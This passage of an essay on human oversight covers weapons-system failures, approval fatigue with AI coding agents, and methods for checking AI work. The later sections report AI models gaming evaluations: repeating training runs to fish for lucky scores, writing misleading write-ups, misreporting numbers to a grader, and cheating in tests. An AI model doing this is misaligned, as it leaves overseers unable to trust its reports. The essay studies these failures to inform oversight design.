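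The Tornado's failure to reply was also weaker evidence of a missile than it seemed. If one coalition flight in 1,000 had faulty identification equipment, 41 friendly flights would have failed to reply, compared with nine real missiles. Most of the 41 would not have looked like missiles in other ways, but the Tornado did. Nine of the ten objects that Patriot engaged as ballistic missiles were real, but the only object it engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado.

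The Board concluded that a largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but suited this war poorly. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted better identification equipment and better data sharing between air-defence systems. The crew that shot down the Tornado needed those too, because under a stricter approval rule they would only have had to confirm what the same screen showed.

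After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. That prevented further mistakes. But Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war, though fortunately there were no more missiles to intercept.

According to Brookings, Army operators must now engage aircraft manually, but they typically use automatic mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. Operators usually have more time to decide when the target is an aircraft. But the computer's classification determines which procedure applies, and in 2003 it did not classify either of the planes that were shot down as an aircraft, so the manual procedure would not have saved them. The Army also added more oversight of firing decisions and now teaches crews to question classifications,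 which addresses the error more directly.

Larry Lewis, who wrote the 2019 report, suggests gaining time by accepting more risk to machines. An uncrewed system can wait or move closer to get a better look, because no crew will die if it waits too long. The idea works best for weapons that defend themselves and would not help a battery protecting a city or a barracks.

### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. About four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire, at least four times as long as the Patriot crew had.

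Investigators for the Navy and Congress blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously fit the evidence to it. In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding puts more weight on the design of Aegis. The system displayed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators in the middle of a battle had to compare readings from different times in their heads or on scratch pads. They may also have mistaken the airliner's shrinking distance for a falling altitude.

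Alternatively, Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received accurate information about the Navy aircraft, not the airliner. Nobody has established which of these mistakes produced the report of a descent.

The Patriot crews should have doubted their computer, but telling operators to trust machines less would not have saved the airliner, because the crew of the Vincennes should have believed their computer. A display that showed the word "climbing" might have prevented the shootdown.

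### Blaming the design process

Ding argues that accidents like these begin with how the military buys software. In the usual "waterfall" method, officials set the requirements, and a contractor then designs, builds and tests the system in sequence. The people who will operate it have little say until the end, when changes are expensive. This can leave them with confusing displays, hidden faults they might have helped to find, and known faults that are too expensive to fix.

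Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, a contractor for the Aegis system on the Vincennes, had used similar systems in the Vietnam War. He pressed for Aegis to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, but lost the argument. The official report on the Vincennes shootdown mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. Patriot's fault in identifying friendly aircraft had appeared in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it.

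Ding's clearest example is from 1991, when a Patriot missile defense system failed to intercept a Scud that hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. Patriot's software tracked missiles less precisely after running for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted crews would run the system for so long.

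Ding presents this as an alternative to the theories of normal accidents and high-reliability organisations. Several of these faults were known in advance, and Ding doubts that even experienced operators would have had enough time or information to overrule Patriot. Ding accepts that the false track behind the F/A-18 shootdown fits the theory of normal accidents better.

The explanation convincingly shows where some of the faults came from, but it is weaker as a general theory. If most military software follows the waterfall method, the method alone cannot explain why some systems fail disastrously and others do not. Ding contrasts these failures with a planning tool that the US Air Force used during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, whose developers worked closely with users and fixed an outage within 12 hours. But that was a single operation lasting 17 days, and the tool scheduled flights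 rather than firing missiles.

Hawley also criticises the waterfall method, so the two accounts overlap. They differ more over the remedy, as Hawley wants crews with much deeper expertise, while Ding wants operators involved when the system is designed. An operator who knew Patriot's weaknesses could have helped with either remedy.

### Twenty seconds for a target

The Patriot and Vincennes crews had little time because they thought they were under attack. Human reviewers can be just as rushed when they face no such threat. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants and possible bombing targets.

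The report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to check that the person was a man. According to the officers, the army knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were marked by mistake. Checking for a man's voice or name would catch a woman on the list, but not a man whom the system had wrongly linked to a militant group.

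The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The army's description of its rules and the officers' description of their work could both be accurate. Records of how long analysts spent on each target, and how often they rejected one, would help show whether analysts followed those rules in practice.

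If the officers are right, the army chose the time limit. One officer spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names would finish in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Thirty officers could have spent ten minutes on each name in the same time. Some targets may have been urgent, but a reviewer checking whether someone belongs to an armed group is not under the same time pressure as one facing an incoming missile, so the need to react quickly cannot justify a 20-second check here.

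### What the American directive requires

Most requirements in the 2023 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, apply before a weapon is used. The directive sets no minimum time for human judgement and does not require a person to approve each attack. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask for further instructions. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them, although the deputy defence secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

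The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review. These include supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the systems do not target people. Patriot in automatic mode appears to fit this description when it defends a base. The exemption is based on the argument that people react too slowly, which makes sense for a salvo of missiles. But it also means that the type of weapon that shot down the Tornado can be exempt from one of the main checks.

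Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements for testing and training. On paper, these requirements address the failures in Iraq well, but the Army had test results before 2003 and did not act on them adequately. Hawley is sceptical of such rules because air-defence systems had long been subject to a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody clearly defined. In practice, officials could say they met it by having "a warm body at the system's control station".

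### The decision in Geneva

International rules may eventually go further. On 21 November 2026, after more than ten years of talks, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to start drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons. The convention restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, and its 128 member states decide by consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether the instrument should be legally binding.

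The agreed wording is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia refused the word "negotiate". Russia maintains that existing law already covers these weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but a majority is not enough under the consensus rule.

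The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". The experts had worked from 2024 to 2026 under an earlier mandate to formulate elements of an instrument, and according to a United Nations transcript they adopted their final report by consensus in September. Under the new mandate, they will move on to the instrument itself, but any member can still block the result, so both reactions are reasonable.

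The definition of an autonomous weapon will matter as much as the legal form. UN guidance describes one as a system that identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. A Patriot battery in automatic mode can do that, even though its crew may intervene. Lavender, as the officers described it, would fall outside the definition because a person approved each target. A treaty that used this definition alone could restrict a missile defence that needs to act in seconds but not a bombing that a person approved in 20 seconds. To cover both, the experts would have to specify what a person must be able to know and do before an approval counts as control.

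## What happens when there are more decisions than people can review?

An army can properly review a finite list of 37,000 targets by assigning more officers, but AI agents keep producing decisions for as long as they run. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person has to approve each one. At 30 seconds per action, the reviews would take about 83 hours a day, which is more than ten people could do in eight-hour shifts. If the company doubles its agents, it has to double its reviewers too, and it loses much of the labour it hoped to save. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe a dilemma in which agents lose much of their practical value if people review every action, but oversight becomes nominal if people see or control too little.

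Thirty seconds is a realistic but not generous time for a review. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) timed 80 volunteers who each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. Many of the violations were visible only in the agent's earlier steps. In their main example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks fine to anyone who has not followed the earlier steps.

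Each volunteer used one of four displays. The last column of the table applies the median time to 10,000 requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Time for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 45 hours |
| Its exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 65 hours |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 107 hours |
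| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 92 hours |

Better review often took longer, but arranging the facts saved time compared with the plain log. It may also have reduced unsafe approvals, although that difference could be chance. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests and blocked 14% of the safe ones. At that rate, if all but one of the 10,000 daily actions are safe, reviewers would needlessly block about 1,400 a day. Reviewers at work would see unsafe requests far less often than the volunteers did, so they would probably block fewer safe requests but miss more unsafe ones.

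When reviewers fall behind, either the agent waits or the action goes ahead without them. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Shanghai hospital that set a time limit. If a doctor disagreed with the computer's warning about a prescription, the prescription went to an online pharmacist. If the pharmacist didn't respond within 30 seconds, the system issued it. This happened to 295 of the 1,384 prescriptions that went to a pharmacist in 2024. A limit like this puts the human on the loop rather than in it, because the action goes ahead unless they intervene. Time probably runs out most often when the pharmacist is busiest.

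### Checking a sample

A company that cannot review everything can check some actions at random. If a share *p* of actions is dangerous and a reviewer checks *n* of them, the chance that the sample contains at least one dangerous action is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous. A reviewer who spends two and a half hours checking 300 actions has about a 3% chance of seeing a dangerous one. If the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions they see, the chance of finding one falls to about 1.5%. If the company checked 300 actions every day, a dangerous one would first appear in a sample after about a month, on average, and by then more than 30 others would have gone ahead unreviewed.

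Security teams also have to find a few real attacks among many alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites a measurement at one large centre, where about 0.01% of daily alerts came from true attacks. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) reports that a typical company's security team may receive more than 17,000 alerts a week, over half of them false. Reading 17,000 alerts for 30 seconds each would take about 142 hours, not including time to investigate them.

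Random checks are much better at finding common faults. If 1% of the agents' actions share a fault, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. By the same arithmetic, a sample of 300 with no faults is good evidence that fewer than 1% of actions are faulty. But at a rate just under 1%, the company could still have almost 100 faulty actions a day. A company can therefore use sampling to learn that its agents often waste money, but not to rule out that one will ever delete a database.

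Reviewers can prevent more harm by checking the actions that would do the most damage. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In the example, 0.8% would be 80 actions a day, which a person could review in 40 minutes at 30 seconds each, or in under seven hours at five minutes each.

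The figure is rough because Anthropic's own model did the classifying, often without information about the wider system in which the agent was working. The approach also depends on the program that picks out the 80 actions. If it wrongly labels a deletion as reversible, no person will review that deletion.

### The test with 1,053 people

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve commands one at a time. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for many users and published a comparison of the two methods in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were being evaluated in a coding study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the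 displayed text had changed.

The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated check stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped about 17% of them early in a session, but only about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts.

That fall looks like approval fatigue, a decline in attention after repeated requests. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session. Testers who clicked through everything may have been more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, which would exaggerate the effect. Fatigue also cannot explain most of the misses, since people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

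The automated check missed 116 commands. Testers stopped six of those, which shows how much a person would add to the check.

| Arrangement | Commands stopped, out of 1,053 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tester alone | 143 | 13.6% |
| Automated check alone | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either can stop the command | 943 | 89.6% |
| Both must object to stop it | 137 | 13.0% |

Adding the person raised the share of commands stopped by 0.6 percentage points. Testers stopped 15% of the commands that the check also stopped, but only 5% of the 116 it missed. If the two had failed independently, people would have caught about 16 of those 116. The commands the check missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, as with the shared errors described earlier.

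In the example company, with one dangerous action a day, the check alone would miss one about every nine days. Adding people who performed like the testers would stop one more dangerous action about every 175 days. At 30 seconds per action, each extra dangerous action stopped would take about 14,600 hours of review, or about seven years of full-time work. The company could probably buy more safety for the same money by improving its backups and limiting what its agents can access.

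The last row of the table describes a tool that asks the user whenever the automated check stops a command, and then does what the user decides. If users decided as the testers did, they would allow 800 of the 937 dangerous commands the check had stopped. A prompt that warned them of the danger might make them more careful, but the experiment did not include one.

### How far to trust the result

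The testers were working on code that was not their own, in an environment built for the study. A programmer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully, although one with a deadline might not. Since each person saw only one planted command, the 143 who stopped it may have been careful or just happened to look at the right moment. If some people are reliably careful, a company could do much better than 13.6% by finding them and assigning them to review.

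The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not give a false override rate for either side. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block, but that figure does not separate justified blocks from needless ones.

Anthropic also sells the product, and it gains when customers let agents work for longer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Cursor, a competitor whose agent deleted PocketOS's data, has its own automated review. Cursor's Gomes and McPeak write that one reason for it is that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Both companies have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

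Records of real use support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those in which people approved the commands, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. Users chose between the two arrangements, so the groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and an AI model judged how serious the harm was.

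Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is compatible with the experiment, because examining one important change is a different job from answering a fiftieth prompt. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes how a human reviewer stopped a harmful code change that an AI agent had proposed during a 2026 test by the institute. Software maintainers usually know their code well and have a reason to refuse changes that look odd, while the testers had neither advantage.

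If an attacker finds one command that gets past an automated check, the same command may work against every customer. Human reviewers notice different things, so some of them might stop it. In this experiment, though, that variety made a difference for only six of the 116 commands.

### Warnings that doctors click away

Hospitals have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. Their computers warn doctors about risky prescriptions, and doctors can usually dismiss the warnings. Although doctors click to override a warning rather than to approve an action, as they would with an AI agent, a careless click lets the action go ahead in both cases.

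In 2013 a hospital gave a 16-year-old patient 38½ antibiotic pills instead of one. EyeWorld, a magazine for eye surgeons, retells the case from the physician Robert Wachter's account. The ordering software had defaulted to a dose per kilogram of body weight, and an alert appeared when the doctor signed the order. The doctor, busy with other sick children, took it for another meaningless alert and closed it. According to The World (2016), the patient swallowed every pill, had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived. The nurse who gave him the pills told Wachter that he had seemed a good kid for taking them all.

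*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners around New York. Clinicians might be overloaded with alerts that tell them little, or they might get used to an alert over time. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care and accepted about a fifth of them. They also received about 1,000 drug alerts a year and accepted almost none.

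The evidence favoured overload. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional one they received per visit. At that rate, a clinician who received three more per visit would accept about a third as large a share. Acceptance also fell when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. Seeing more patients made no difference, and responses to six new reminders did not decline over the following months.

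The study compared clinicians with one another and did not change how many alerts they received, so something else could have caused the result. Many overrides are also justified, so a low acceptance rate is a poor measure of how much clinicians miss. Still, if the finding holds for AI agents, removing pointless requests should help more than giving reviewers fewer cases.

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review found 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital redesigned the system, which cut the number of alerts by 75%, and doctors accepted the new system more readily. If the redesign kept every significant alert, the clinically significant share rose from about one in twelve to about one in three. However, a hospital that cuts alerts may also remove one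 it later needs.

Making a warning harder to dismiss may also help. Tang and colleagues examined 123,914 prescriptions flagged by computer in the Shanghai hospital. When doctors received only a reminder, 1% of the flagged prescriptions were never issued. The share was 54% when doctors had to change the prescription or write a reason for keeping it, and 97% when the system blocked the prescription until they changed it. The three levels probably covered different kinds of mistake, so the extra effort may not explain the whole difference. Writing a reason also takes time, and few companies could require it 10,000 times a day.

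### Switching the questions off

Many users of coding agents respond to the large number of approval requests by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these cases, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off.

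Developers who keep approval prompts do not always read them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents write. Nearly two thirds said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords, without looking closely. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were only slightly less likely to do this (61%, compared with 67% of the rest). Those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do it (70%, compared with 43% of the others). Heavy users may hear about more problems, so the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, and the difference remained.

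These are self-reports from a sample that does not represent all developers, but they suggest that a company cannot assume developers who review code carefully also take care over approvals. It also should not treat a long run of approvals as a sign of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that people may approve out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving.

Some users may be moving from approving an agent's actions (in the loop) to monitoring it and stepping in when needed (on the loop). In its February 2026 data, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Supervising this way could be a sensible use of limited attention, but people mostly interrupted to supply information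 or corrections, or because the agent was slow, and few could have stepped in during the nine seconds that the PocketOS deletion took.

Another option is for the agent to ask for approval once, before it starts work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some agents already request approval of a plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users approve 97% of single requests but reject 39% of plans, which suggests they read the plans. A plan is easier to judge because users know what they wanted and can see whether the agent has understood it.

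But the two rates do not measure how well people catch dangerous actions. Most single requests are harmless, so approving 97% of them may be close to correct, and someone can reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design. A plan also leaves out whatever the agent improvises later. PocketOS's agent decided to delete the storage only after its credentials had failed, so approving a plan beforehand would probably not have prevented the deletion.

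### Letting a program choose the questions

If a program handles routine actions and refers the rest to people, they have fewer requests to read, and a larger share of those deserve attention. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether this leads to better decisions by having 113 people who did not work in software supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

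People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model had passed on to them, including all seven that overreached. They spent longer on each decision (about 12 seconds, compared with 8) but still approved 46% of the overreach. Some of it was mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm the flight, which most people approved, so the result is not comparable with missing a dangerous command. But there is no sign here that people become stricter merely because a program has given them fewer actions to review.

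A third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private information. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach, the worst result of the three. Participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

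The "never" rules blocked all 31 overreaching actions they covered, but people chose "never" only 16 times out of 140. A ban on spending money would also have stopped the assistant from booking the airport ride the user wanted. Ten of the 16 bans were on reading private information, the only one of the four categories that none of the day's tasks required.

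## Can people check work that exceeds their own ability?

Reviewers may have all the time they need and still be unable to tell whether an AI system's work is right. Hiring more reviewers or letting agents do less can help a company with too many decisions to review, but it does not solve this problem. A patient with a free afternoon cannot check a surgeon's plan, and a minister may read every page of an economic forecast without noticing that its main assumption is wrong. But a reviewer does not always need to match the system's ability, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it.

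### When checking is easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 10,403 takes a while by hand, but anyone given 101 and 103 can confirm the answer with one multiplication, without knowing where it came from. P versus NP, a famous open question in computer science, is whether problems whose solutions are easy to check are also easy to solve (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*). Most researchers think they are not.

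Claims that something is absent are much harder to check. If an AI reports an input that crashes a program, a reviewer can try it in seconds. But if the AI reports that no input crashes the program, a reviewer could try a million inputs and still not be certain about the rest. People often want a safety review to show that something is absent, such as a serious side effect of a drug.

A check can also be easy but measure the wrong thing, like the simulated landing that scored perfectly but would have killed the pilot. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. A model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the test.

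### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics is the field where a weak reviewer can most easily check stronger work. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, the author states a theorem and its proof formally, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Even leading mathematicians have wanted this help. Lee (2026) recalls in *(auto)formalization, but why* that Peter Scholze proposed a Lean project in December 2020 to find out whether a difficult proof was correct. A team finished the project in July 2022.

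AI systems now write both the proofs and the Lean code. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This means that multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^2.25 arithmetic operations, and no method can achieve a lower exponent. Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University called the 111-page manuscript "poorly written, long and obfuscated", according to Faisal. People can accept the result without reading the manuscript, because software can check the Lean version. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an outside rebuild of that version, which two separately written proof-checking programs accepted.

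A person still has to read the statement of the theorem to check that it means what the headline says. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, found that the file containing the statement is short and readable. It defines which programs qualify, counts each operation as one unit, requires the output to equal the product exactly, and defines the exponent. A tool called Comparator can then confirm that the proof establishes exactly this statement from Lean's three standard axioms. The one mismatch Maier noticed is that the theorem in the manuscript allows division, while the Lean version does not. This matters little here, because a 1973 result shows that division does not change the exponent over infinite fields.

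A mismatch between the formal statement and the intended one can also make a theorem trivial. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) presents a deliberately misleading version that replaces exact equality with a subtraction. When Lean subtracts a natural number from a smaller one, the answer is 0, so 6 − 20 = 0. The pair 3 and 3 therefore satisfied the altered statement for every even number from 6 upwards, and the proof passed all six kernel checks. An audit of 999,998 even numbers found that the pair was a correct answer only for 6.

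In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven small files that all compile, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Automated checks exposed some of the tricks, but three of the files passed every check, and only a person reading the definitions could see what was wrong with them.

These are planted tricks, but honest translation goes wrong too. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, with the accompanying Lean proof and found that they do not correspond. They also show that no program can translate ordinary mathematical prose faithfully in every case. This result concerns the worst case, and a person may still be able to check one short statement. Someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true can ignore the written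 argument, so the mismatch matters mainly to people who want to learn from it.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which included some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, considers such code a valuable signal but recommends further tests when an AI wrote it. In November it reported that nobody had yet run those tests systematically on OpenAI's collection.

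People also have to work out why a correct proof matters. The matrix multiplication paper also contained an important result on how hard it is for a circuit to tell whether all the items in a list are different. Faisal reports that OpenAI had not flagged this result, and that Zamir and Ryan Williams of MIT spotted it after publication. If Lean accepted a proof that an attack works on one kind of encryption, specialists would still have to establish whether the attack threatens the systems that people use.

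### Write-ups of experiments

Most work has nothing like a kernel. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research organisation Epoch AI of whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, SDPO, has an AI learn from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, without internet access. After an adjustment for training speed, Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

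The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated near-identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances at a lucky score. Fable 5 described its repeats in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups described the new mechanisms in detail, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue.

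Reporting only the best of many runs can make a useless method look effective. Suppose a method has no effect, and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 20 runs will on average score about 1.9 points above the true value. A reader who sees only that score cannot detect the problem, however capable they are, because a run really did produce that score. The reader needs to know how many runs there were, or to have someone run the method again.

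A reviewer's lack of knowledge is harder to compensate for. Epoch AI also tested GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra based its method on a partial copy of SDPO and did not mention it. A reviewer who had never heard of SDPO could easily have thought Astra invented the method.

Epoch AI's researchers caught all this because they knew the field and could read the models' working notes. But they had to check every result, which took up much of the time that an automated researcher should save. Even someone who is looking for cheating can be fooled. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who writes as peralice describes testing whether Claude Fable 5.2 would take forbidden shortcuts in programming tasks. After reading the model's accounts of its solutions, peralice concluded that the automatic grader had wrongly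 marked them as cheating. The grader was right, because the code used different numbers from the ones the model had reported.

Training may make this worse. Mitchell and colleagues worry that tired overseers end up rewarding whatever reads smoothly, and an earlier study offers some support. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on human approval and then asked people with limited time to judge the answers. The models became more convincing but not more correct, and people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24% on questions about a long text and 18% on programming problems.

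### AI critics

A second AI can help a weaker judge by searching the work for faults and listing specific problems. The person then decides whether each problem is real, which is usually much easier than deciding whether anything in the work is wrong.

The best-known test with people is already dated. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, human judges preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the model caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. It also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones, so they helped mainly by rejecting the model's false reports.

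That division of labour depends on the person's ability to recognise a false complaint. The laypeople in the skin-condition experiment described earlier could not do the equivalent, and when the AI was wrong, its explanations misled them. A critic that finds nothing is a bigger problem, because the person must still judge whether the work is sound and now has more reason to assume that it is.

### Debate between two systems

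In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending one. Suppose two systems disagree about the total of 1,024 invoices. The defender gives a subtotal for each half, and the challenger says which subtotal is wrong. They repeat this with the disputed half until, after ten rounds, only one invoice is left. To settle the dispute, the judge only has to check ten additions and read that invoice.

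*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) shows how much debate could ideally help a judge who can do only quick calculations. With one adviser to supply solutions, the judge can settle every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that computer scientists believe is much larger. Real debaters aren't perfect, and few real disputes divide neatly into parts that are easy to check.

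Early experiments withheld a text from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan, Hughes and colleagues, two models that had read a story debated a question about it, using quotations that a program verified. Human judges who had not read the story answered correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% for judges with no help. However, these judges lacked information rather than ability, and the verified quotations supplied that information. Quotations from a paper will not help a judge who cannot follow its mathematics.

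In a later experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge publicly disputed statements about COVID-19 after either a debate between two AI advisers or a conversation with one. Debate made them about 10% more accurate. The gain was 15.2% for people who started with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% for sceptics, who most needed to change their minds. Experts already agreed on the answers to all the claims, because otherwise the researchers could not have scored people's judgements.

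Debate can also fail when both sides are honest about what they know. A false argument may have 1,000 plausible steps and a mistake in only one of them. A challenger who knows the conclusion is wrong may still be unable to say where the argument fails, and a judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the mistake. Barnes and Christiano (2020) encountered this in debates between people and named it the obfuscated arguments problem.

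### Splitting the task

The third method breaks the work into parts small enough for a person to check. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI had a model summarise short passages of a novel, then summarise the summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. A reviewer could judge any single step without reading the novel. People who had read it gave 5% of the finished summaries a score of 6 out of 7, about the average for a human summary, and gave another 15% a score of 5. Models have improved a lot since then, but the experiment exposed a weakness that does not depend on the model. A reviewer who checks only one chapter has no way to know whether a detail that seems minor there will help explain the ending.

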